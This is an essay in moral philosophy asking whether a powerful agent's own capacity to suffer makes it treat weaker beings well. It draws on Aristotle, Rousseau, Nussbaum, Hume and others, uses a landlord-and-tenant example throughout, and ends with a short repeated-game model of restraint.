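# Does shared vulnerability to harm make a powerful agent kind to weaker beings?

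## What shared vulnerability means and what it could predict

Two parties share a vulnerability when both can come to harm. Philosophers and religious teachers have long treated this as a source of kindness, reasoning that someone who has felt pain, hunger or fear will understand it in others and spare them. The idea matters most where one party has power over the other, meaning one-sided control over what happens to it, as a ruler has over subjects or a farmer over livestock. If the capacity to suffer makes the strong gentle, the weak can take some comfort from it, but otherwise their safety has to come from something else.

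The idea that shared vulnerability is a reason not to harm others is old. Access to Insight's *Dandavagga*, a translation of the chapter on violence in the early Buddhist collection called the Dhammapada, begins with the line "All tremble at violence; all fear death." It then instructs listeners to put themselves in the other's place, and neither kill nor cause anyone else to kill. People who already tremble at violence apparently still need that instruction. Other verses in the chapter warn that oppressors will not find happiness hereafter and that people who hear harsh words may strike back. Those reasons could move even a listener who cared for nobody else.

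After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the philosopher Judith Butler gave this idea a modern form in *Precarious Life*. Butler asked where a vow to protect others from the kinds of violence "we have suffered" could come from, if not from grasping a common human vulnerability. Butler also conceded that the United States had mostly reacted the opposite way, with rage, tighter borders and unilateral bombing. Another philosopher, Ann Murphy, holds that the experience of vulnerability often moves people to retaliate, and that vulnerability does not by itself point to any particular conduct. Gilson (2013), in *Ann Murphy, Violence and the Philosophical Imaginary*, answers that people lash out because they want never to feel so exposed again, whereas Butler had in mind staying with the feeling long enough to see other responses. That is fair to Butler, but it means the outcome depends on what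 people do with their vulnerability, not on vulnerability alone. In a later text published by Verso Books, Butler too denies that vulnerability can serve as the foundation for a new politics.

Gilson adds that without vulnerability nobody would need ethics at all. It is plausible that ethics is needed only if someone can be harmed, but that doesn't settle whether those who could do the harm must be vulnerable too.

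Every tyrant could suffer too, which is evidence against the intuition that shared vulnerability makes the powerful kind. Plutarch, in *Life of Pelopidas, 29*, describes Alexander of Pherae, a tyrant in Thessaly in the fourth century BC, who buried some men alive and dressed others in the skins of boars and bears before setting hunting dogs on them. Alexander once walked out of a performance of Euripides' *Trojan Women* because he was ashamed to let the citizens see him weep for Hecuba and Andromache when he had never pitied anyone he murdered. He also knew that he was in danger. According to Plutarch, in *Life of Pelopidas, 35*, he slept in an upper room guarded by sentries and a chained dog, until his wife's three brothers killed him in his bed. Plutarch wrote more than four centuries later and liked stories with a moral, so the tears may be an invention, but we don't need his account to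 know that mortal men order killings.

### Four senses, and linked welfare

Part of the disagreement arises because "vulnerability" covers several different relations, which an imaginary case helps to separate. A landlord owns a house near the river in a town that floods, and her tenant rents the ground floor. She decides whether to repair the pump and renew the lease, and how much rent to charge. He makes no such decisions about her home.

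Both of them can drown, fall ill and grieve, and both need food and a dry place to sleep. This *shared susceptibility* means that both have needs and can suffer, whether or not either is in danger now. It holds even in a dry summer, and would hold if the landlord lived on a hill in another country. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, call this vulnerability inherent, because it comes from having a body, needs and attachments. They also distinguish being vulnerable to a harm from facing it now. All humans can starve, but most people in affluent countries do not face life-threatening hunger day to day.

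Now suppose the landlord lives two doors down, also on the ground floor, and the river is rising. She and the tenant have *shared exposure*, meaning that both face the same danger at the same time. An epidemic, a famine or a military draft can put rulers and ruled in the same position. Rogers and colleagues use a flood as an example of what they call situational vulnerability. A family with insurance, savings and public help recovers from the damage to its home, while a family without them may suffer a catastrophic and lasting loss. If the landlord has insurance and the tenant does not, the flood threatens to ruin only him, so calling them equally exposed overstates what they share. Rousseau wrote that kings have no pity for their subjects because they never expect to be ordinary men. He was describing a lack of shared exposure, since kings are as susceptible to harm as anyone.

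Two parties have *mutual vulnerability* when each can harm the other or withhold something the other needs, unlike a flood, which neither of them causes. The tenant may be the only person in town who can keep the landlord's old pump running, or his complaint may bring an inspector to the house. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher whose theory Rogers and colleagues discuss, holds that a person is always vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular threats, so one has to check in each case who is vulnerable to whom. If the tenant cannot find another home and the landlord can fill the rooms within a week, he is much more vulnerable to her than she is to him. Goodin holds that this imbalance gives her both a special responsibility towards him and the opportunity to exploit him.

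Butler writes in *Precariousness and Grievability* (2015) that we each have the power to destroy and to be destroyed, and that this binds us to one another. This describes some pairs of people and nations much better than others. Mutual vulnerability also reduces power by definition, because power is control that the other side lacks. If a tenant can harm his landlord as much as she can harm him, he is no longer the weaker party.

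*Past suffering* means that the powerful party once suffered what the weaker party is suffering now. Twenty years ago the landlord was a tenant herself, and the river flooded her out of a basement. She now lives on the hill, where the water can't reach her. She may remember the cold and lower the rent, or she may conclude that she got through it and her tenant can too. Butler's question about the vow doesn't separate past suffering from shared susceptibility, although not everyone who is susceptible to a harm has suffered it.

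*Linked welfare* is a separate relation, in which one party becomes worse off when the other does, through feeling, kinship or design. The tenant may be the landlord's son, or she may sleep badly when she knows he is sitting in a wet room. The lease may also set the rent as a share of his wages, so that her income falls when he is ill. Their welfare can be linked in these ways even if the flood doesn't threaten her and the tenant does nothing to her.

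The economist Amartya Sen used the word "sympathy" for the case in which concern for others directly affects one's own welfare. Peacock (2019) points out in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that sympathy depends on knowledge and can remain a feeling without leading to action. A landlord who never hears that a tenant's room is wet isn't troubled by it. If she does hear, she could relieve her distress by buying a new pump, but it might be cheaper to avoid the tenant's calls.

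### Benevolence, restraint and the kinds of empathy

"Treating the weak well" can also mean two things. *Benevolence* is acting for another's good for that other's sake, even when it requires sacrifice and nothing compels it. *Restraint* is not harming another, for whatever reason, including fear or profit. Alexander of Pherae showed restraint, but not kindness, when the Theban general Epaminondas marched into Thessaly. In Plutarch's account, the terrified tyrant sent envoys to explain his conduct, and Epaminondas went home with Pelopidas, the Theban commander whom Alexander had been holding prisoner. A threat can also make a tyrant more dangerous, and Epaminondas had moved slowly because he feared that Alexander, if he grew desperate, would turn on his prisoner.

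Benevolence and restraint often look the same from outside, and both can motivate a single act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Altruism* describes a driver who slows down near playing children because she cares about them and wants to avoid punishment for reckless driving. An observer could tell how strong her concern is only if she were on a road where nobody would catch her. The entry separates weak altruism, in which the other's good is at least part of the motive, from strong altruism, in which the agent expects to lose by helping. Benevolence needs something close to the strong kind, since helping the weak will sooner or later require the powerful to give something up. Some decent acts come from neither benevolence nor restraint. A landlord who mends the pump only because she promised to has a moral motive, keeping her word, but is not acting out of concern for the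 tenant.

Linked welfare makes it harder to sort selfish motives from altruistic ones. Sen called action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a person pained by another's pain gains relief by helping. Peacock argues that expecting relief does not make it her goal. Sen contrasted sympathy with "commitment". Philip Pettit explains in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2023) that this is an altruistic attitude that Sen thinks rational choice theory cannot make sense of. A committed landlord would sleep soundly even if a tenant's home were damp, but would still think it wrong to leave it that way. Sympathy, by contrast, no longer protects the tenant once the landlord stops being pained by the tenant's suffering.

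The terms for the powerful party's state of mind also need careful definition. In *Empathy*, Cuff and colleagues reviewed forty-three definitions, which disagreed on, among other things, whether empathy is a matter of thought or feeling. In *Lying Because We Care*, Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) distinguish three things that researchers often group together. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing what another feels or needs. *Affective empathy* is feeling something of what another feels. *Compassion*, which older texts often call pity, is concern for a sufferer and a wish to relieve their suffering. Each can make the others more likely, but they predict different behaviour.

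A landlord with only cognitive empathy may know how much her tenant fears losing his home and use that fear to raise his rent. A landlord with affective empathy feels some of his fear, but may mainly want to stop feeling it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* offers this as one reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan: the priest and the Levite crossed the road because the beaten traveller's distress overwhelmed them. Even compassion can fail to serve the other person's good, as when it leads someone to overpraise the work of a writer who hopes to improve. Lupoli and colleagues had participants judge a badly written essay in private and then give feedback to its writer. Participants who had been led to feel compassion for the writer inflated their feedback more, partly because they gave more weight to sparing the writer's feelings.

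Shared susceptibility probably matters most for affective empathy, because it is hard to see how a being that feels nothing could feel some of another's fear. Knowing about fear seems to depend less on feeling it, since doctors know a good deal about illnesses they have never had.

### What it takes to predict good treatment

A trait predicts good treatment if it is more common among agents who treat the weak well (the kind, for short) than among those who do not (the cruel). The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

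likelihood ratio = share of the kind who have the trait ÷ share of the cruel who have the trait

Suppose 90% of kind landlords have been through a flood. If 90% of cruel landlords have too, the ratio of the two shares is 1, and a prospective tenant who hears that a landlord has been through a flood learns nothing about whether he is kind. If only 30% of cruel landlords have, the ratio is 3. The tenant multiplies his earlier odds by the ratio, so even odds that the landlord is kind become 3 to 1. A direct count gives the same result, since of 100 kind and 100 cruel landlords, 120 have been through a flood, and 90 of those, or 75%, are kind.

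The result still depends on the starting odds. If only one landlord in ten in a town is kind, the odds of kindness are 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 1 to 3, so the landlord with the flood stories is still more likely to be cruel than kind. Shared danger could also predict kindness without causing it. Landlords who live by the river share the danger with their tenants, but they may also be poorer than landlords on the hill, or have known their tenants since school. If that is why they behave better, moving the other landlords down to the river would not improve their behavior.

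Every human being is susceptible to harm, so the trait is as common among cruel people as among kind ones and can't predict which a person will be. One cruel person, such as Alexander, is enough to show that it is not sufficient for good treatment of the weak. To learn whether it is necessary, one would have to find powerful agents without it and see whether any of them treat the weak well, and human history contains no such agents. People do differ in degree, and Rogers and colleagues note that age, health, disability and social support all affect how vulnerable a person is. But comparing frail people with robust ones gives only weak evidence about a being that cannot suffer at all.

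A made-up example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose 50 out of 100 powerful humans treat the weak well, and compare them with 100 equally powerful agents that cannot suffer.

| Agents that cannot suffer but treat the weak well (of 100) | Share of all the kind who can suffer | Share of all the cruel who can suffer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
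| 90 | 36% | 83% | 0.4 |

All three rows are consistent with the same evidence about human behavior. In the bottom row, a capacity to suffer would be a bad sign for kindness. This could be true, because fear and need give people motives for cruelty that a being without fear or need would lack.

The other senses of shared vulnerability vary among people, and different kinds of evidence bear on them. Laboratory experiments can test causes by assigning people to conditions at random, but the stakes are small and the effects may be brief. Studies of people who have suffered involve real hardship, but people are not exposed to it at random. In natural experiments, chance decides which lawmakers share a danger with the public, so researchers can study causes where the stakes are real, though usually only for a narrow set of decisions. The history of dominant groups shows what people did with great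 power over long periods, but it rarely isolates the effect of one trait. Other animals care for and dominate one another without human institutions, but their motives are hard to read. Human treatment of animals comes close to testing shared susceptibility on its own, since a hen can suffer but can hardly retaliate. However, all humans are susceptible to harm, so there is no group of people without that trait to compare them with. Researchers can add or remove a simulated agent's needs at will, but a programmed need may not involve any suffering.

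## The philosophical argument that vulnerability gives rise to compassion

The first systematic version of the argument is Aristotle's account of pity in the *Rhetoric*, a handbook on persuasion from the fourth century BC. He defines pity as pain at the sight of a serious harm that someone does not deserve and that we might expect to happen to us or a friend soon. He was teaching speakers how to move an audience, so he describes when people feel pity and does not address when they should.

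Whether people can feel pity depends on whether they expect harm. People who are completely ruined cannot feel it, because they think the worst has already happened. Nor can people who imagine themselves immensely fortunate, because they think their good fortune includes safety from harm. Those who do feel pity have survived some misfortune, or are old, timid, or educated enough to take a long view. A man with living parents, a wife or children can also feel it, because his family could easily be harmed. A ruler who fears nothing for himself might therefore still pity a bereaved subject because he has a son of his own.

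According to Aristotle, too much fear also destroys pity, because panicking people are absorbed in their own danger. He tells of the Egyptian king Amasis, who wept when he saw a friend begging but not when he saw his son being led to execution, because that sight was terrible and terror drives out pity. If this is right, an epidemic that threatens both rulers and their subjects could make the rulers more compassionate while it is still some way off, and less so once it reaches their own households.

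Aristotle adds that we pity people who resemble us in age, character, social standing or birth, because their misfortunes seem more likely to happen to us too. If so, the powerful are less likely to pity the weak, who rarely share their standing. This fits the tyrant Alexander of Pherae, who wept in the theatre for a queen, a character close to him in rank.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau took up the idea in Book IV of *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, in which a tutor sets out to make a young man humane. Rousseau offers three maxims about pity. We put ourselves in the place of people worse off than we are, never of those who are happier. We pity only the misfortunes we know we could suffer too. How much we pity someone depends on how much we think he suffers, not on how great the harm is.

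Rousseau thinks kings do not pity their subjects because people pity only the misfortunes they could suffer themselves. He says the rich are hard on the poor for the same reason, since they have no fear of becoming poor. He also thinks the Turks are kinder than Europeans because nobody's rank or wealth is safe under their arbitrary government, but his only evidence for this is the tenderness he finds in Eastern romances. Alexander is a counterexample to the argument, because his constant fear of assassins did not make him kinder to his subjects.

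Rousseau illustrates the maxim with a line from Virgil's *Aeneid*, in which Dido, the queen of Carthage, says that she has known misfortune and is learning to help the wretched. But Dido is describing past suffering, whereas the kings lack fear of future suffering. The landlord who once lost a basement flat to the river, and now lives on the hill, remembers misfortune as Dido does but doesn't fear it. She doesn't fit Aristotle's definition of pity, though she does fit his looser remark later in the chapter that people generally feel pity when they remember similar misfortunes or expect them.

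### The argument step by step

Aristotle and Rousseau did not set the argument out in premises, but it can take this form:

1. The powerful agent can suffer and has needs. (*Shared susceptibility*)
2. It believes that what is happening to the weaker party could soon happen to it or to those it loves. (*Shared exposure*, as the agent sees it. On Aristotle's looser remark, *past suffering* can stand in for it.)
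3. If it believes this, and thinks the harm serious and undeserved, the other's suffering pains it. (This pain creates *linked welfare*.)
4. The pain moves it to relieve the suffering, or at least not to add to it. (*Linked welfare*)
5. So the powerful agent treats the weaker party well.

The list does not include mutual vulnerability. If the tenant could ruin his landlord, she would have a reason to be careful with him but no new reason to pity him, and if he frightened her badly enough, she would pity him less.

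The first premise is true of every human ruler, but the second doesn't follow from it. The landlord on the hill knows that she will die one day and can still be sure that the river won't reach her. For Aristotle and Rousseau, compassion depends on people believing that they are exposed to harm. Power can take that belief away, either by making them safe from a particular harm or by only making them feel safe, while leaving them as susceptible as ever. Aristotle treated it as obvious that great good fortune dulls the response to suffering, and psychologists have since run experiments on whether power does.

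Rousseau's remedy is to correct the feeling of safety. He wants the tutor to show his pupil that nobody can be sure of being alive in an hour or rich in a month, and to use sights that frighten him, because memorizing the lesson coldly won't work. This is sound advice for people who overrate their security, as most fortunate people probably do. It is less useful for those who really are secure, such as a king who rightly thinks he will never be a serf. For an agent that really could not go hungry or be injured, the lesson would be false.

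The argument also has a logical gap, because Rousseau's maxim makes the expectation of harm necessary for pity but does not make it sufficient. Aristotle comes closer to making it sufficient with his general principle that whatever we fear for ourselves excites our pity when it happens to others. But he also requires that the sufferer be innocent and that the onlooker not be in a panic.

In the earlier *Discourse on Inequality*, Rousseau had described pity as an inborn dislike of seeing any sentient being suffer, which acts before reflection. If that account is right, the argument would not need its second premise, because kings would pity their subjects without expecting to share their condition. James (2024), in *Rousseau and Kant on the Moral Value of Compassion*, reconciles the two books by treating pity as a natural feeling that lies dormant until education awakens it. That seems the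 best reading of Rousseau, but it implies that a king whose education never awakened his pity would not feel it for his subjects.

The third premise gives the powerful other ways to avoid pity. They may decide that the weak deserve what they get. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum draws on research by the sociologist Candace Clark, who found that Americans sympathise with bad luck but are less ready than Europeans to see poverty as bad luck. Nussbaum also cites the sociologist Michele Landis, who argues that President Roosevelt won support for the poor in the 1930s by presenting economic disaster as something like a flood or a dust storm. The powerful can also doubt that the weak feel much. Rousseau thought the rich console themselves for the harm they do to the poor by assuming that the poor are too stupid to feel it.

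The fourth premise, that the feeling leads to action, is weaker than it looks. Carr (1999), in *Pity and Compassion as Social Virtues*, points out that Aristotle includes an impulse to revenge in his account of anger but no impulse to help in his account of pity. Rousseau's pity does affect conduct, but Warner (2016), in *Pity and Human Weakness*, argues that it mainly restrains people. It leads them to pursue their own good with as little harm to others as possible, which rules out gratuitous cruelty but requires no sacrifice. Two critics, Richard Boyd and Clifford Orwin, think pity is too passive to make citizens fight injustice, and Boyd even fears that it turns them into voyeurs who enjoy the sight of suffering. Warner replies that Rousseau expected the energy for great undertakings to come from a moralised form of *amour-propre*, the concern for one's standing in the eyes of others,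 rather than from pity. This answers the objection to Rousseau, but it means the weak depend on their rulers' pride for anything beyond restraint.

The argument has a further problem when the powerful party caused the suffering. Nussbaum discusses a scene in Sophocles' *Women of Trachis* in which Hyllus blames the gods' negligence for the agony of his father, Heracles, and says that the events call for compassion from the humans present but are a cause for shame for the gods. Nussbaum concludes that it would be hypocritical to weep over a plight one has caused, and that compassion requires the onlooker to see the disaster as coming from outside. A landlord who let the pump rust is in the gods' position. She may mend it out of guilt, but guilt is a different motive from compassion, and the argument doesn't show that she will feel guilty.

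### How Nussbaum changed the argument

Nussbaum's view of the second premise changed. Her 1996 essay "Compassion: The Basic Social Emotion" attributes three beliefs to the person who pities: that the suffering is serious, that the sufferer did not mainly cause it, and that the pitier's own possibilities are similar to the sufferer's. A later essay on her work, *Compassion and the moral emotions (Nussbaum)*, quotes her as saying that each belief seems necessary and that the three seem sufficient together. She was explaining Aristotle's account, but Carr reads her as adopting it, with good reason, since she wrote in her own voice that another's pain will concern me only if I acknowledge "some sort of community" between us.

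Five years later, in *Upheavals of Thought*, Nussbaum says she will depart from Aristotle because compassion requires a different element, and the belief in similar possibilities is "not strictly necessary". In her 2002 lecture *Compassion & terror*, she gives two examples of compassion that doesn't depend on this belief. People feel compassion for animals without basing it on any imagined likeness to them. People also imagine that "an invulnerable god can have compassion for mortals", and she sees no conceptual confusion in the idea.

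Nussbaum therefore came to see the belief that we could be in another's situation as an aid to compassion rather than a condition of it. She still thinks it a very important aid, because human imaginations are limited and the belief is part of how we grasp how bad the other's situation is. *Compassion: Human and Animal* (Nussbaum, 2008) calls it an avenue to compassion for most people and a safeguard against the human habit of denying that we are animals. But she holds that someone can be convinced that pigs and chickens suffer on factory farms without trying much to imagine being one.

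The hen example counts against the second premise, because a woman can feel compassion for a hen without thinking about her own exposure to anything. It doesn't count against the first premise, because she can feel pain, as the hen can, and her own experience of pain may be how she knows that the hen's situation is bad. Only the god lacks susceptibility altogether, and the god is imaginary. If the idea of such a god feeling compassion is coherent, compassion without vulnerability is possible in principle, but we can't infer from this how often an invulnerable being would have it.

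Nussbaum replaces the requirement of similar possibilities with what she calls the *eudaimonistic judgement*, after the Greek word for a flourishing life. The onlooker must judge that the sufferer matters in her own life. Nussbaum insists that this is not egoism, since the onlooker can value the sufferer as more than a means to her own happiness. A landlord on the hill can meet this requirement if she cares about her tenant, even if her own house stays dry.

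The difficulty is then explaining why he would matter to her. Nussbaum says a vivid story can make someone care about a stranger for a while, but the concern seldom lasts unless the two deal with each other regularly. She borrows an example from Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher. A humane European who heard that an earthquake had swallowed China would express sorrow and then sleep soundly, but he would lie awake if he knew he would lose his little finger the next day.

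Danger can lead people to care about a wider group while making them more hostile to those they still see as outsiders. Nussbaum went to the first baseball game in Chicago after the September 11 attacks, where the crowd honoured firefighters and even cheered the visiting team from New York. Later in the game, people began to chant "U-S-A", and some directed the chant at an umpire who had ruled against their side.

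Some of what Nussbaum writes fits badly with the idea of a compassionate god. *Compassion and the moral emotions* also quotes *Upheavals of Thought* as saying that "surrendering omnipotence is essential to compassion". She is writing about how human beings learn compassion, and elsewhere she warns against people who demand complete control over everything good in their lives. Her remark is consistent with a compassionate god if humans have to give up the wish for omnipotence but a god could be kind from birth. But a god who counted mortals among its important goals would not be wholly invulnerable. Even if nothing could injure it directly, its welfare would be linked to theirs, and it would have something to lose whenever they suffered.

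### Whether such pity is self-centred

Carr mainly objects that Aristotle's pity is about the person who feels it. On Aristotle's account, we pity only people who are close to us or like us, and only for harms that might befall us. Carr says that we would then not pity the Asians whom Idi Amin mistreated in Uganda, or a beggar we do not know. He also uses an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, who observed that we can feel compassion for someone with napalm burns without believing that we will ever be burned that way.

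One reply is that Aristotle describes the circumstances in which people feel pity, and these need not be the purpose of pity. A man who has had a kidney stone may be quicker to notice that a colleague is in pain, and still act entirely for the colleague's sake. This answers the charge that pity is selfish, but not the charge that it is narrow. People who pity only those whose harms they expect to suffer themselves will overlook many others, even if their motives are unselfish. Nussbaum's later account in *Upheavals of Thought* answers the second charge better, because it doesn't require people to expect the same harm. Carr wrote before that book appeared and was criticising her 1996 essay.

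Carr proposes that compassion depends on entering another person's "heart and mind" and seeing what the harm means given that person's values, rather than on expecting to suffer the same harm. Pitying people like ourselves takes little imagination, so compassion is valuable to a society because it can reach people who are unlike us. If he is right, the weak would benefit, because a king could learn to understand a peasant without fearing that he might become one.

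But Carr also holds that compassion by definition involves a shared experience of suffering, though its kind and degree may differ between the two people. On that definition, a being incapable of suffering could not feel compassion. His account therefore weakens the second premise and strengthens the first. Nussbaum's god is compassionate only if the word can mean concern and a wish to relieve suffering, with no pain of one's own. Such compassion might help the weak just as much, provided it led to action.

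Imagination can also make others seem too familiar. Euripides staged *Trojan Women* soon after the Athenians had voted to kill the men of the rebellious colony of Melos and enslave its women and children. The play invited its Athenian audience to pity the Trojans for a similar fate. Nussbaum notices that Hecuba, the Trojan queen, addresses Zeus by the title of an Athenian official, and wonders whether the audience came to see the humanity of foreigners or only imagined the Trojans as Greeks. If they only imagined Greeks, they could have pitied the Trojans without thinking about what Athens had done to Melos.

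*Comments on Arenson*, a reply to a paper on Epicurean views of pity, makes a different objection. People look down on those they pity, partly because they fear falling into the same condition and use a little contempt to distance themselves from it. Someone who pities a slave may also accept slavery as a fact of life, whereas outrage would reject it. The commentary recommends compassion instead, meaning identification with the sufferer without fear or condescension. The distinction is useful, but it counts against the argument that vulnerability gives rise to compassion. If the expectation of harm that Aristotle describes causes the contempt, making the powerful feel more vulnerable could lead them to pity the weak more and respect them less.

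### Stoics, Nietzsche and Kant

The Stoics, a school of Greek and Roman philosophers, thought that pity rests on a mistake. They followed Socrates, who held that a good person cannot be harmed. As Nussbaum explains in *Compassion: The Philosophical Debate*, a later chapter of *Upheavals of Thought*, they believed that one's own reason and will matter most, and that people who feel compassion overrate money, health and other goods that luck can take away. Epictetus, who had been a slave, said that tragedy is what happens when chance events befall fools.

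Nussbaum replies that the Stoics cannot then explain what is wrong with cruelty. Seneca told masters not to beat their slaves or use them sexually, yet he asked what harm it did a man to be a slave. If nothing done to the body harms a person, beating a slave does him no harm either. This is a strong objection to the Stoic doctrine. But Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic and a Roman emperor with about as much power as a human being can have, wrote that nobody could harm him and that he could not be angry with wrongdoers, because he and they shared in reason and were made to work together. He drew gentleness from the belief that he could not be harmed, which is the opposite of what Aristotle would predict.

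Nussbaum doubts that many people could live as Marcus Aurelius did. He trained himself to see sex as the rubbing of membranes and life as a puppet show, and she thinks he gave up love for anyone in particular and gained only a "watery" concern for everyone. She may be right about what he gave up, but his example suggests that an agent can have reasons for restraint other than pity.

Friedrich Nietzsche, writing in the nineteenth century, accepted much of the Stoic case against pity. According to *Comments on Arenson*, he saw pity as a sign of weakness in both the person who feels it and the person who receives it, and preferred hardness, power and creativity. Nussbaum defends the value of pity, answering that someone who rejects it fails to see what a beggar's life is like, or what it is to lose an only child. Nietzsche's view still agrees with Aristotle's as a description of the powerful,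 since both connect pity with weakness. A strong man who took Nietzsche's advice would confirm that the weak cannot count on pity.

James argues that it is too simple to count Immanuel Kant among the enemies of compassion, as Nussbaum and others do. Kant held that a kind act has full moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, and he distrusted compassion because it comes and goes and can motivate the wrong action. But he also thought that we have an indirect duty to cultivate it, so we should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons rather than avoid them. He called compassion a temporary stand-in for reason, which adds a motive where duty alone would be too weak.

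James thinks pity also teaches people that others have purposes of their own. Before Rousseau's pupil learns pity, he loves his sister the way he loves his watch. Pity makes him ask what other people want and why they suffer when they don't get it. James suggests that Kant needs something like this, since someone who saw others as mere tools would never notice that he owed them anything. Adults who compete for a living are always tempted to see others as tools again, so they still need compassion after they have learned to reason about morality.

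Kant also describes a *holy will*, one that always acts on the moral law because no self-interest conflicts with it. Such a will would not need compassion. If such a will is possible, a being without weaknesses could treat the weak well, and would do so more reliably than any human. However, Kant defines the holy will as good, so we cannot infer from the concept whether a powerful being without needs would have one.

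One of Kant's arguments for helping others seems to depend on our needing help ourselves. He argues that we cannot will that everybody follow a rule of never helping those in need, because we have needs and depend on one another. An agent that never needed help would lose nothing under such a rule, so it is hard to see how this argument could oblige it to help. Kant has other arguments that might still apply, including the principle that rational beings must never be used merely as means.

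### A being that nothing can harm

The *Principal Doctrines* of the Greek philosopher Epicurus begins with the claim that a happy and eternal being has no trouble of its own and makes none for anyone else. Such a being feels neither anger nor partiality, because these emotions are signs of weakness. If so, taking away an agent's vulnerability removes a motive to help others, but it also removes a motive, such as spite, to harm them.

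Translators of *Principal Doctrines, 1*, disagree about the second emotion. Robert Drew Hicks translates it as "favour" in one version, which suggests that the god takes no side in human affairs. Saint-Andre translates it as "gratitude". A being without gratitude can't be won over by gifts or prayers, but it might still be generous unprompted. Even if "favour" is right, Epicurus was describing a god and did not recommend the same detachment to people. *Comments on Arenson* quotes his Roman follower Lucretius as saying that everyone ought to have compassion on the weak.

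Epicurus's point is a serious objection to the assumption that an invulnerable being would be cruel. But invulnerability alone is not enough to conclude that the being would do no harm. Epicurus's god is blessed as well as safe, so it already has everything it wants. A being that could not suffer but still had plans might find weaker beings in its way, and it could remove them without anger, as a landlord who wants to build on the site can evict a tenant she likes.

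## The argument from reciprocity and mutual threat

A landlord who is willing to evict a tenant she likes may reconsider if he can take her to court. Another philosophical tradition bases fair treatment on this kind of caution. In this view, people who can harm each other have reason to treat each other fairly, even if neither cares about the other. This gives the powerful a reason for restraint toward the weak, but not for benevolence, and the reason weakens as the weak become less able to harm them.

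Thomas Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by plotting in secret or by joining forces with others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart makes a similar point in the chapter "Laws and Morals" of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He observes that even the strongest person must sleep, so nobody can dominate others for long without help. People who want to survive therefore have a reason to accept rules against killing and theft, provided others accept them too.

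Hart stresses that these facts could have been different. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own species. If people were as hard to injure, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. If a few people were immensely stronger than everyone else and needed less rest, they might gain a lot from aggression and little from compromise. Hart thinks relations between states already look like this, and that international law has stayed away from matters states consider vital because they differ so much in strength.

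The point about sleep also applies only to individuals, because a class of masters can take turns keeping watch. Hart notes that a legal system needs enough people to accept its rules willingly, and that these people can then use their combined power to subdue everyone else. In slave-owning societies, the masters could be considerate of one another, but their mutual vulnerability did not protect the slaves, whose killing they could treat as a waste or as an offence against the owner.

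### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asks what people would owe to beings that could not hurt them. He thinks justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, exists only because it is useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for seizing whatever might save him, no matter who owned it.

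Hume then imagines a species living among humans that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment." He concludes that the laws of humanity would oblige us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing, since they would have to give up whatever we wanted. Our compassion and kindness would be their only protection.

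*Hume on Resentment* points out that such creatures are rational, so they can obey orders, hand over possessions and resent their low status. Presumably they can also suffer, as their masters can. On Hume's account, then, shared vulnerability to suffering isn't enough to give anyone a claim of justice. The creatures lack one because they cannot retaliate against their masters.

Hume says that animals are plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians were in it too, and that the Europeans threw off every restraint of justice "and even of humanity". His example counts against the hope that gentle usage will take over where justice stops. He is more hopeful about women, whom men in many nations have reduced to something like slavery. Men are strong enough to keep up this tyranny if they stay united, but he says women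 usually divide them by persuasion and charm. That presumably works only because men want something from women that they can't get by force alone.

The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, thinks Hume is less harsh than he sounds. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume says that a rich man has a moral obligation to share part of his surplus with people in need. British law at the time required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants through local property taxes. Sugden argues that for Hume a duty of humanity can be as strict as the duty to repay a debt, and that the two differ only in the feelings that produce them. This reading is persuasive, but it leaves the creatures' safety dependent on their masters' sympathy, which power may weaken.

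### Rawls and the two musicians

In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) adopts much of Hume's account. He says that questions of justice arise when people live close together, goods are moderately scarce and nobody can dominate the rest. He adds that everyone is vulnerable to attack and that others can unite to block any one person's plans.

Rawls denies, however, that justice is whatever bargain people would strike in that situation. He discusses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and each can disturb the other. Braithwaite's method of fair division gives Matthew twenty-six evenings to play and Luke seventeen. Matthew gets more because he has the stronger threat. He would rather both played at once than neither, whereas Luke prefers silence, so Matthew minds a failure to agree less. Rawls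 replies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

Rawls proposes that people choose principles without knowing their own strength, wealth or talents, so a strong person would have to consider that she might turn out to be weak. But a real landlord knows that she owns the house. She can use Rawls's method to work out what is fair if she already wants to be fair, but the method gives little reason to expect that she will want to be.

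### A repeated game between the strong and the weak

A simple game shows how much mutual vulnerability protects the weaker party. Suppose a strong and a weak party deal with each other in rounds, such as yearly leases. The strong party gets *c* in each round it cooperates. If it exploits the weak party, it gets a larger payoff *e* once, but the weak party then stops cooperating and retaliates. From then on, the strong party gets *w* − *h* per round, where *w* is what it can get without the weak party's cooperation and *h* is the harm the weak party can do.

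A number δ (delta) between 0 and 1 gives the weight of each round relative to the one before. It is low if the strong party is impatient or the relationship may soon end. The totals are:

- cooperating every time: *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − δ)
- exploiting once: *e* + δ(*w* − *h*) + δ²(*w* − *h*) + … = *e* + δ(*w* − *h*)/(1 − δ)

If *e* is greater than *w* − *h*, cooperation pays at least as well when

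δ ≥ (*e* − *c*)/(*e* − *w* + *h*)

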